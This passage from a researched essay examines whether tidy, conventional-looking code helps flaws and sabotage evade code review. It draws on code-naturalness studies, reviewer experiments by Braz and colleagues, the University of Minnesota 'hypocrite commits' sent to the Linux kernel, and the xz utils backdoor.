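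One bug in Netty, a toolkit for network programs, shows why the method can work. The programmer had confused two functions with similar names and called the wrong one. The correct function appeared three times elsewhere in the same file, whereas the wrong one never appeared in a similar context. The faulty line scored 6.0 bits, and the corrected line 1.3. A reviewer who knew the file might have noticed the faulty line for much the same reason.

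Another Netty bug had the opposite pattern. Someone copied an error message from elsewhere in the project and forgot to change the name of the variable it printed. The model could easily predict the copied text, so the faulty line scored only 2.7 bits, while the corrected line scored 8.4. A reviewer who relied on these scores would have skipped the faulty line and questioned the correction.

This was an ordinary mistake, but it matters for sabotage because the project already used every piece of the line. Such code has low cross-entropy by definition, whether or not the pieces are in the right place. A language model trained on a project's habits is therefore poor at detecting sabotage by somebody who has studied those habits.

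Ray and colleagues also found that more ordinary-looking bugs lasted longer. They divided the buggy lines into three groups by how long each had stayed in the code. Lines that programmers fixed within about nine months looked much stranger than those in the two longer-lived groups, with standardised differences of 0.62 and 0.75. Fixing the shorter-lived bugs lowered the scores by about 2.7 bits on average, but fixing the longest-lived ones didn't necessarily lower the score.

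This fits the idea that familiar-looking faults escape notice, but the researchers offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Strange code may be easier to find and repair, or it may cause failures that users run into quickly. Only the first explanation concerns how the code looks to a reader. The data also exclude bugs that reviewers caught before the code entered the project. If reviewers are good at catching strange-looking bugs, the study will underestimate how strange faulty code is when it first reaches them.

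Oddness was most useful for choosing which code to inspect when time was short. With enough time to inspect only 5% of the code, ranking files by cross-entropy did 30% better than one standard statistical method based on each file's history, and slightly worse than another. With time for 20%, both history-based methods did better than cross-entropy. For single lines, cross-entropy performed about as well as two popular static analysis tools, and sorting the tools' warnings by cross-entropy improved them. This fits Wheeler's tables, where oddness and automatic checks tended to expose different contest entries.

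*Judging a commit by its cover* (2016) applied the same measure of oddness to the messages describing more than 120,000 commits and found a statistically significant relationship between a message's oddness and whether the software then built successfully. With so many commits, even a relationship too weak to help a reviewer could be statistically significant.

All of these were presumably honest mistakes that nobody was trying to hide. Because odd code is more likely to contain errors, reviewers have good reason to slow down when they read it, and equally good reason to relax a little over ordinary code. A saboteur can exploit this by making malicious code look ordinary, and these figures don't show how often ordinary-looking code is malicious.

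### How often reviewers find security flaws

Reviewers spend a lot of their effort on the appearance of code. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) found that roughly a third of code reviews contained feedback about following conventions. Di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned potential security flaws, according to the survey of earlier work in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts reviews and the other counts comments, and they come from different projects. Security flaws are also rarer than formatting mistakes.

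Earlier research was mixed on whether reviewers catch security flaws. According to Braz and colleagues, Thompson and Wagner looked at more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that code review reduced security bugs. Several other studies found that more reviews and more reviewers helped, but a study of Chromium contradicted them. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) had people review web applications specifically for security, and the reviewers were not very effective at finding the flaws. The applications contained SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in web programming, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command.

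In their own experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security. The change failed to check user input properly, and the researchers randomly assigned each reviewer one of two versions of this mistake. One allowed SQL injection. The other accepted a negative number, which gave the user a benefit they shouldn't have had.

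Reviewers found the SQL injection much more readily than the negative-number flaw, although both could be spotted from the visible code and had similar fixes. Programmers come across SQL injection in textbooks and even in jokes. The negative-number flaw was less familiar, so reviewers had to imagine the attack.

The two versions were about equally tidy. The researchers had asked two senior developers to check the change and had removed any other design problems. The difference in detection therefore came from recognising a kind of flaw. A database command assembled from a user's text looks wrong to someone who has learned about SQL injection, even if it follows the style guide, but it may look normal to someone who hasn't. Whether code seems odd thus depends partly on the reader's training, which formatting rules and token counts don't capture.

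After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and let those who had missed it look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 still did not, even though they had fewer than 150 lines to search and knew that a flaw was there. A reviewer of a sabotaged patch would know far less. The improvement among the others could have come from the warning or from reading the code twice, since no group reread it without being warned.

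### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the effect of the warning from that of the second reading. They randomly assigned 150 people to four groups, which all reviewed the same 160-line change for registering users of a website. One group received no special instructions. The researchers told another group that they were interested in security and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining two groups got the same security instructions and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items tailored to the change.

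The change contained two flaws. If saving a new user failed, the program copied the user's private details into an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers found both flaws in a trial run of the task.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
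| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's own table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

Telling reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find the flaws. Counting both flaws together, uninstructed reviewers made 8 of 66 possible discoveries (12%), while those whose only instruction was to focus on security made 44 of 82 (54%). Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. The percentage found was about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large difference for a few sentences of instructions.

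Naiakshina and colleagues had seen something similar in people writing code. They asked 40 computer science students to store passwords and mentioned security to only half of them. Twelve of the students who heard about security used at least some protection, while none of the others stored the passwords securely.

Reviewers were assigned at random, so the instructed group presumably didn't know more about security than the uninstructed group. They used knowledge that the uninstructed group probably had too. The reviewers' own explanations support this. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the leak into the log most often said they had been concentrating on something else. One admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only person in that group who found the leak worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about private information in logs.

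Lack of knowledge still mattered for the weak password protection, as many reviewers who missed it did not know that MD5 was unsafe. Others assumed that somebody else would deal with it, and one expected "some separate security assessment". This is a form of trust, but in a later check of the code rather than in its author, who was not someone the reviewers knew.

Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the leak of private details into the log, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant for the password flaw. This may be because finding the leak requires following the private details through the program, whereas someone who knows about MD5 can recognise the password flaw from those three characters. But reviewers who found a flaw may also have taken longer because they stopped to describe it.

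The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, which was surprising because even the general list contained two items that pointed to the planted flaws. But the groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. For the password flaw, reviewers given the tailored checklist scored seven percentage points higher than those given the plain instruction, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range from 13 points worse to 28 points better. Earlier studies of formal code inspections had produced conflicting results on whether checklists helped.

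The instruction may also make reviewers flag harmless code, but the experiment doesn't show how often, because nobody reviewed a version of the change without flaws. A maintainer who hears "focus on security" before every patch for a year may also react less strongly than a volunteer who hears it once. The participants were probably keener than average, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end.

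### The comparison that is still missing

The experiments by Braz and colleagues show that experienced people often miss serious flaws in tidy code, but not that tidiness is the reason, because the experiments included no untidy versions for comparison. The code also belonged to no existing project, so it had no local conventions to follow or break. A test of the central idea would need to vary the style of a change while keeping its flaw the same, and none of the studies described here did that.

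The researchers chose well-known vulnerabilities and made sure reviewers could find them from the visible lines. A saboteur would choose flaws that are harder to find, so real detection rates could be lower than those in the table. They could also be higher, because a maintainer knows the project, has tests and tools, and will have to work with the code afterwards.

A direct test would randomly assign each reviewer one of two versions of the same flawed change, one in the project's own style and one in a different style. Adding harmless changes in both styles would show whether odd-looking code merely attracts more complaints, including false ones.

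Reviewers find so few flaws to begin with that a further drop would be hard to detect. If only one reviewer in 33 notices a leak of private details, conventional style can hardly reduce the number further. The password flaw is somewhat easier to study because more reviewers find it. Suppose that 21% of uninstructed reviewers find it in foreign-looking code and conventional style halves that rate. An experiment would need about 185 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 370 is more than twice as many as Braz and colleagues had across four groups. Telling everyone to focus on security would raise the starting rate and make smaller effects easier to detect, but the experiment would then only test reviewers who are already looking for security flaws.

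## 2020 and 2021: the hypocrite commits sent to the Linux kernel

In August 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, doctoral student Qiushi Wu and assistant professor Kangjie Lu, ran an experiment on Linux kernel developers who did not know they were taking part. They wanted to find out whether a small patch that appears to fix a minor bug could introduce a serious flaw. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". Each would look harmless by itself but supply the last missing condition for a vulnerability in the kernel.

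Unlike the 2003 backdoor attempt, Wu and Lu's patches went to reviewers, so they test more directly whether reviewers notice a deliberate flaw in ordinary-looking code. The test was very small, though, and the dispute over its ethics has attracted much more attention than its results.

### Five patches from two invented people

Most of the facts come from two documents published after the row broke out. The University of Minnesota researchers reprinted the emails in *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, ten people from the kernel community, published its findings in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* on 5 May 2021.

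Between 4 and 21 August 2020, the researchers sent five patches to the kernel's mailing lists from two sock puppets, George Acosta and James Bond. These false identities made the patches seem independent of the university. The table follows the researchers' numbering, not the order in which they sent the patches.

| Patch | Sender | First reply | Reviewer's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
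| 1 (meant to be flawed, but valid) | Acosta | After 7 days | None | Merged |
| 2 (flawed) | Bond | After 7 hours | Nearly the same as a bad patch from 2019 | Rejected |
| 3 (flawed, according to the researchers) | Acosta | After 4½ hours | A different memory error, and untidy handling of failures | Sender never replied |
| 4 (flawed) | Bond | After 6 days | Position of the added lines | Sender withdrew it |
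| 5 (an honest fix) | Bond | None | Developers knew the name was false | Ignored |

Reports of the affair put the number of patches at three, four or five. The Board listed all five patches sent from the two accounts. The researchers say they sent patch 5 from the wrong account by accident while preparing the study, and the Board found some support for this in the group's earlier work. Excluding it leaves four, the number in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). A count of three can refer either to the patches described in the researchers' paper (1, 2 and 3) or to the ones the researchers count as flawed (2, 3 and 4).

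No deliberately flawed code entered the mainline kernel. Patch 1 did get in. The researchers intended it to do harm by adding a single error message at a particular point, but according to the Board, they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works, and the patch was fine. The researchers later conceded that their paper should have explained this. Kernel developers removed the patch in 2021 anyway, because they don't accept code from people who hide their identity.

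The exchange over patch 1 also casts doubt on the study's safety procedure. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote that as soon as a maintainer said a patch looked good, they pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. They said maintainers had confirmed this in all three cases. The emails they released four months later contain no such exchange. In his first reply to patch 1, the maintainer said he had already applied it. About 18 hours later, "Acosta" tentatively asked whether the order of two steps mattered, and the maintainer didn't think it did. If the patch had been as harmful as the researchers first believed, a harmful change would already have been in a kernel repository by the time they raised the problem.

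### What the reviewers noticed

Patch 2 failed because a reviewer recognised the change the next morning. Somebody unconnected with the university had sent almost the same one in 2019, and maintainers had accepted it and then had to undo it because it introduced a memory error. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, remarked "Nice name..." and mentioned that he had given a whole talk about the earlier episode.

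The researchers hadn't known about the 2019 patch, but they argued afterwards that it supported them, since the same flaw had once got through. That is a fair point against taking the rejection as proof of careful reading, because reviewers caught the flaw only once it was familiar to them. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". Patch 2 wasn't a backdoor, but stopping it also took some luck and some manual review.

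The reviewer of patch 3 pointed out a separate memory error, called the function's handling of failures "kind of rubbish", and gave the sender a numbered list of improvements. The researchers say that he overlooked the flaw they had planted. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, the commenter error27 (2021), evidently the reviewer, replied that there was no flaw. The planted line would have been dangerous only if the program had already discarded an object it still needed, and another part of the program prevented that from happening. He had told the researchers so, and they had disagreed.

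His list included moving the cleanup steps to the end of the function. That would have put the planted line after the step it supposedly endangered, removing the alleged flaw whether or not he had seen it. A request for better structure can therefore make a harmful line harmless by accident. His complaints also covered the function's existing code, so the sender would have gained little by imitating it.

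Patch 4 is the researchers' strongest example. The Board wrote that the maintainer had found it incorrect, but his email doesn't quite support this. He asked whether the three added lines would be better in one place, and suggested tidying the function. It was "Bond" who then said the patch was "meaningless", because the program already did the same cleanup elsewhere, and apologised for the trouble. A real saboteur could have moved the lines as suggested and resubmitted the patch, and nobody knows whether the maintainer would then have noticed the flaw.

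He had also replied with a friendly "Hi James", more than two weeks after Kroah-Hartman's joke about the name. The Board says developers knew by then that the name was false, and that they left patch 5 unanswered for that reason. But the kernel has many mailing lists, and developers on this one evidently hadn't heard about the suspicion.

Reviewers identified the planted flaw in one patch and missed it in another, and the two sides disagree about whether the third contained one. Jonathan Corbet of LWN wrote that the reasons for rejection "were not always the bugs in question", in an article that Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes.

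### How much three patches can prove

The Board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended", whereas Wu and Lu had presented the same episode as showing that hypocrite commits were practical. Three flawed patches can't establish either claim. If every such patch had the same probability p of acceptance, maintainers would reject all three with probability (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. The outcome is therefore compatible with reviewers accepting most such patches or almost none. Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, likewise considered three submissions too few for any meaningful statistics.

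Both sides were also judging their own work. The researchers had a paper to defend, and the Board's ten members included Kroah-Hartman, who had reviewed patch 2 and later led the response to the affair.

The researchers had better evidence in the 138 earlier patches they collected, in which other people had introduced bugs. These show that patches with harmful side effects do get into projects. But a collection of reviewers' failures can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out similar patches that reviewers stopped. The people who wrote the patches were also presumably honest, so the collection doesn't show how well someone would do who deliberately chose flaws that were hard to notice.

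The study had no proper comparison group, such as sound patches of the same size sent from similar accounts. Wu and Lu did send two sound patches by accident, and maintainers merged one and ignored the other. With so few patches, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers were responding to the flaws or were reluctant to take small fixes from strangers.

The researchers did not vary the style of their patches. All of them looked like ordinary small kernel fixes, with a few changed lines and a short explanation. Two of the three flawed patches named the earlier commit they supposedly fixed, and the third quoted a report from an automatic testing tool. No reviewer complained about the formatting, but the researchers sent no badly formatted version for comparison. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a conventional appearance from the effects of a plausible explanation or a flaw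 that was hard to spot.

The patches' explanations may have mattered more than their formatting. In a comment below Edge (2021), *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, the user wtarreau pointed out that the university's patches all gave a good justification for fixing some potential problem. To check that justification, a reviewer would have to repeat the author's supposed analysis, which takes a very long time. Perfect formatting doesn't shorten that work, and a reviewer who is short of time may accept the author's conclusion instead.

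The sock puppets had no track record either. Edge suspected that a maintainer might look less closely at a simple bug fix from a university address, but the study's patches came from free email accounts. At most, Wu and Lu tested how kernel reviewers treat newcomers. Reviewers would probably have had a harder time with patches from a contributor with years of accepted work.

### Honest patches that looked like sabotage

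On 6 April 2021, after the group had been quiet for seven months, another member, Aditya Pakki, sent five patches under his own name. A kernel developer questioned one of them the next day, and a second developer rejected it the day after. On 20 April, Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop submitting "known-invalid patches" and accused his professor of experimenting on the review process again.

Pakki replied that the patches came from his new static analysis tool, whose "sensitivity is obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. He asked maintainers to reject anything from a University of Minnesota address by default, and prepared to undo 190 of the university's earlier commits. Another 68 needed manual review first. Other developers had already had to repair or remove some of the patches, which he considered proof that the group's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

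But Pakki had been telling the truth. On 22 April the Board stated that the new patches appeared to have been sent in good faith, and it later accepted that they were unrelated to the 2020 study. The patches were still bad, and maintainers had merged an incorrect one, which they removed at its author's request. None of the deliberately flawed patches from the study had been merged.

Kernel developers had now misread the group's intentions twice. In 2020 they took deliberate flaws for a beginner's mistakes, and the reviewer of patch 3 spent time trying to teach someone who already knew that the patch was bad. In 2021 they assumed that errors typical of a beginner were deliberate. They could not have determined intent from the code, because a careless author and a malicious one can write the same lines. Their reading of the patches changed along with their opinion of the author between August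 2020 and April 2021.

The kernel's reviewers were mostly right about the code. They turned down the flawed patches of 2020 without suspecting malice, and the patch that set off the row in 2021 had failed review almost two weeks before Kroah-Hartman accused anyone. Through their mistakes about intent, they lost mainly time and goodwill. When Wu asked him by email in August 2020 about malicious contributors, Kroah-Hartman had argued that everyone makes mistakes and that developers should check everybody's patches the same way. He wrote that he trusted people because they would stay around to fix what they got wrong, not because they would always be right.

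That is a sensible definition of trust, and the sock puppets didn't meet it, since "Acosta" ignored the advice on patch 3 and never returned. But a reviewer couldn't have relied on this as a sign of sabotage, because plenty of honest newcomers also disappear after criticism.

The ban on university addresses was a poor defence against a repeat, because the study's flawed patches had come from free email accounts. It also blocked honest contributors at the university. It worked better as a sanction, because it made the university answer for what its researchers had done. The university's computer science department suspended the research the next day.

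### Eighty-five people and 435 commits

The Board decided to remove flawed patches "regardless of intent", which was the only practical policy because nobody could establish the intent behind several hundred old changes. The re-review covered 435 commits by the researchers, their colleagues and a few unrelated people at the university. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), David Wheeler, whose study of underhanded code appears above, counted 85 developers in the Board's list of thanks.

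| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |

That makes 65 faulty commits, or about 15%. The Board's key suggests that the 39 include patch 1, which was valid but submitted under a false name, so the true number is probably 64. About 80% of the commits were correct, far from "almost universally wrong". Kroah-Hartman dropped the planned removals that proved unnecessary, and Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that he sent in the remaining removals and corrected fixes that May.

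We can learn more about review from these commits than from the three planted patches. Maintainers had accepted dozens of small, plausible bug fixes that were wrong, from contributors who meant well. Nobody had corrected the problems in 39 of them until many developers, now with a reason to be suspicious, reviewed them again. If a saboteur had sent the same kind of patch, it would have been among many honest mistakes.

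The 15% is the proportion of accepted commits that were faulty. It does not measure how often reviewers accepted faulty patches, because calculating that would have required the Board to know how many of the group's faulty patches maintainers had rejected. The Board also had no comparable re-review of other contributors' work. The university's error rate may have been unusually high, since much of its output came from experimental bug-finding tools and dealt with obscure failures that rarely happen in practice. But 85 reviewers might also have found a similar proportion of faulty commits among other contributors' small fixes.

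The affair also made contributing harder for newcomers. Edge quotes the kernel developer Guenter Roeck, who told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know. He thought maintainers would have to assume malice rather than good intentions. If they did, an honest newcomer would face more scrutiny than a well-connected saboteur.

### The argument over consent

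Wu and Lu didn't ask anyone's permission. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they and Pakki explained that maintainers who had been asked "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". As a point about method, this is hard to dispute, since warning the subjects changes what a study measures. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues greatly improved detection even with a general instruction to their volunteers to focus on security.

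The researchers' ethical defence was weaker. Wu and Lu argued that their work was not research on human subjects because they had studied a process rather than individuals and had collected no personal information. The university's ethics board agreed and gave them an exemption. But the researchers hadn't applied for one before the experiment, and the Technical Advisory Board tentatively dates the decision to December 2020, months after the last patch. They admitted wasting maintainers' time and said they had kept the patches very short to limit this.

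Four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, had by then written to the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the researchers had experimented on open-source developers without any sign of ethical approval. They also believed that the researchers had put exploitable code into the kernel. This was wrong, but they could hardly have checked, since the researchers hadn't identified the patches.

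The researchers said they had informed the kernel community before submitting the paper. The disclosed emails show that this consisted of a message Wu sent to the kernel mailing list under his own name on 27 August 2020, asking how maintainers dealt with the risk of malicious patches. He didn't mention that his group had sent any, although patches 1 and 4 were still open at the time.

The disagreement continued in the comments on LWN's announcement of the Board's findings. René Mayrhofer, one of the four who had signed the letter, argued that wasted time counts as harm, and that researchers may deceive people without their consent only in rare cases and under close independent oversight. Wheeler cited the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on human subjects, and the Menlo Report of 2012, which applies the Belmont principles to computing. Both stress informed consent. Theodore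 Ts'o, a member of the Board, speculated that the university was sticking to its position partly because admitting a breach could have had consequences for the work's federal grant.

Another commenter thought the comparison with medical experiments absurd. His employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who clicked, which he found annoying but not unethical. Somebody replied that a company authorises such tests, and that its employees have usually agreed to some monitoring as a condition of their work. Phishing tests seem to me a poor precedent on harm but a useful one on design, because an organisation can approve a test without warning the people who will face it. Wu and Lu could have sought out a few senior kernel developers who would keep the secret and could stop a patch. This would have kept most of the surprise, and stopping patch 1 would not have depended on Wu and Lu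 noticing in time that a maintainer had applied it.

The Linux Foundation asked the university to disclose the patches and withdraw the paper. The researchers withdrew it on 26 April 2021 and published the emails the next day. The university later called the study "ill-conceived", and according to Wheeler the IEEE stated that the paper had not followed ethical guidelines. The kernel developer Pavel Machek pointed out on the mailing list that on 29 April Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's commits in general as made in bad faith, and asked whether the community owed an apology of its own. Kees Cook, replying as a member of the Board, conceded that the wording was "sub-optimal". A few days later he accepted the researchers' apology and thanked them for the bugs they had fixed over the years.

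The Board had promised written guidance, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now provides. Under the guidelines, anyone may study public code, commits and mailing lists. Research on developers requires full disclosure and the explicit agreement of each person involved. Developers who accept patches have consented only to contributions made in good faith. On a strict reading, this rules out even a test that a few senior developers have approved in secret. Researchers could then study only old records and volunteers who know they are in a study.

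The same guidelines ask researchers who send real fixes to state how they found the problem, how it could arise on a running system, how they tested the change and who else has reviewed it. A dishonest author could invent all of this, but invented test results still give a reviewer something definite to check, which a tidy three-line patch with a one-sentence explanation does not.

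## 2021 to 2024: the xz utils backdoor

Whoever used the name Jia Tan spent more than two years building a track record at xz utils, a small open-source project, before adding anything that investigators have confirmed as malicious. The invented contributors in the Minnesota study had no such record with the kernel's developers.

xz utils compresses and unpacks files. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. Linux distributions, which combine Linux with thousands of other programs into a complete system, rely on it heavily. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, cites a count of nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu distributions that depend on it, directly or through other software. In February 2024, Tan published a release that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it let anyone with the right secret key run commands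 through OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Almost five weeks passed before a developer who was looking into slow logins found it.

### A helpful contributor

Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, was a settings file that told code editors how to format xz's source code. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, calls it innocuous, and it could only have affected the code's appearance. By Cox's account, the second patch dealt with an apparent problem in reproducible builds, a technique that people now recommend as a defense against attacks like this one. More small patches followed, and in February 2022 Collin merged the first commit under Tan's name.

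That April, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health but said he should hand over one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

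Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. The journalist Brian Krebs had observed that many of the email addresses in the campaign appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data.

Tan began merging changes directly at the end of 2022. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Collin still read much of Tan's work and often tidied it afterwards, but nobody had to review it first. The xz case is therefore weaker evidence about code review than its fame suggests, because the attacker had become one of the people who decided what to merge.

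In 2023, Tan became a contact for xz at OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for automatically testing open-source programs, and then asked the service to switch off one xz feature during tests. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions. The service accepted it soon afterwards. The feature did conflict with the testing tools, so the request had a reasonable justification, but the backdoor later relied on the same feature.

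An earlier change is harder to interpret. In November 2021, Tan sent a pull request to libarchive, a separate project for handling archive files. Its title described more informative error text, but the change also replaced a function for printing text with a less safe one. The project's reviewers accepted it without alarm. Lins and colleagues consider it the first suspicious commit from Tan's account but are uncertain whether it is related to the backdoor. It is either a rare example of the attacker deliberately getting something past reviewers who had no particular reason to trust Tan, or an ordinary lapse of a kind reviewers often miss.

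### Eight malicious commits

Przymus and Durieux (2025) give the fullest account of Tan's activity in *Wolves in the Repository*. They collected 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and almost 3,000 GitHub events. They classified the discussions and reviews by hand, and used a tool to sort the changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations. They then divided the attack into five phases.

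| Phase | Began with | What Tan mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First patch, October 2021 | Proposed small changes and reviewed other people's code |
| 2 | First accepted commit, early 2022 | Contributed code while other accounts pressed Collin for help |
| 3 | Move to GitHub, December 2022 | Published releases, answered users and became the main contributor |
| 4 | New feature that the backdoor later used, June 2023 | Continued to do most of the project's work |
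| 5 | First malicious commit, January 2024 | Prepared and published two releases with the backdoor |

Przymus and Durieux say the whole period lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give add up to about 2.4. They count only eight of all the commits as malicious, less than 1%, so a commit picked at random for in-depth study would almost certainly have been harmless.

Most of the lines Tan changed were in documentation and translations, and far fewer were in code. Przymus and Durieux argue that such work let Tan stay active and build credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Tan also announced releases, handled users' questions more actively than Collin did, and did "a reasonable job" of reviewing even fairly complicated code.

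Counting lines probably exaggerates the amount of translation. In review notes published on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin reported that the translation files matched those of an outside translation project, apart from differences he could explain, often in spacing. If so, many of the lines credited to Tan were other people's work that a maintainer had merely added. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Tan used automatic translation, because the changes covered so many languages, but Collin's explanation is more mundane. Their study also didn't measure how closely anyone read the documentation changes, so the claim that they escaped scrutiny is a reasonable guess.

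A contributor called Hans Jansen wrote the June 2023 feature to make a calculation slightly faster. Collin reworked part of it and accepted it. Przymus and Durieux can't tell whether it was an honest improvement or part of the plan, but Cox notes that Jansen returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the release with the backdoor.

In hindsight, other things look suspicious too, such as how much time Tan devoted to the project. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), which proposes automated analysis of contributors' behaviour, counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that enthusiastic honest contributors behave much the same way. They also found no direct link between Tan and the other accounts, and they had no access to private conversations, where Tan and Collin did much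 of their work together.

### What people could read in the repository

Tan split the backdoor into two main parts. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual compressed files for testing, and nobody can read them like source code. A note in the same directory, written long before Tan arrived, explained that many of the files were made by hand, so there was no better source than the files themselves. Cox concludes that Tan used this custom to add files that nobody would review carefully.

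Conventional appearance therefore hid the payload, but the convention was about what belongs in a test directory and had little to do with the formatting, naming or comments that reviewers usually mean by style. Any binary file with a suitable name and a plausible description could have satisfied it.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that no test in the first affected release used the files, which may have been one visible clue. However, Collin explains in his notes that xz's test script automatically tests any file added to that directory. On his account, a reviewer who searched for a test that mentioned the new files by name would have found none and had no reason to worry.

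The second part was a change to the build code, the instructions that turn source code into a finished program. Tan put this change, which activated the harmful code, only in the release packages. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Tan created and signed both affected packages and that the change was never in the repository. Without it, the test files were harmless. A reviewer could have read every commit carefully and still not have seen how the backdoor got into the program.

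Kokkonis and colleagues describe earlier attacks that also used release packages. In 2010 and 2011, attackers compromised the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and supplied packages with backdoors for several days. The xz package instead came from someone who was authorized to make it.

The altered build file was also of a type that packaging tools routinely add, so Cox doesn't consider its presence suspicious in itself. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, thought the changes inside it might look benign and well commented to an inexperienced reader. The file didn't have many readers, however, so its appearance may not have mattered. In April 2024, developers of the Guix distribution discussed whether anyone reads release packages. One agreed that nobody reads the generated files in them. Another didn't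 try to read release packages because they have no history, so a reader can't look up who added an odd line or why.

### The slow logins

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who emphasised that he was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time. He measured that the backdoor slowed a failed login from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's own package, but he traced the problem to xz and found that part of the backdoor was "solely in the distributed tarballs", meaning the release packages.

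Freund alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but hardly any finished releases. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

More than three weeks earlier, on 4 March, other people had begun to see Valgrind errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point where the backdoor started. Tan responded on 8 March with a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, then actually stopped the errors the next day by replacing the two harmful test files. Tan explained that the original files contained random data from one computer and that the replacements would be easier to reproduce.

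The code's conventional appearance did not stop Valgrind from reporting errors, just as it had not stopped compiler checks from exposing some of the contest entries. But somebody still had to interpret the errors, and the obvious person to ask was the maintainer, Tan, whose reputation helped to neutralise a warning that did not depend on anyone reading the code.

### Whether closer reading would have helped

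Collin seems to have been a careful reader. After the attack, he reviewed the commits and published the first complete version of his notes on 29 May 2024. He judged most of the changes fine, often noting a repair that he or Tan had made later. He had fixed a memory leak and a copying mistake, simplified overcomplicated code, and restored some optional brackets he preferred.

So Tan's code was competent but didn't conform perfectly, and the corrections did no obvious harm to Tan's standing. This counts against the idea that immaculate style made Collin careless. The small mistakes may even have provided cover, since another one would not have stood out.

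Reading the earlier commits more closely would probably not have helped. Collin reread them knowing that their author was an attacker and still found nothing malicious from before 2024.

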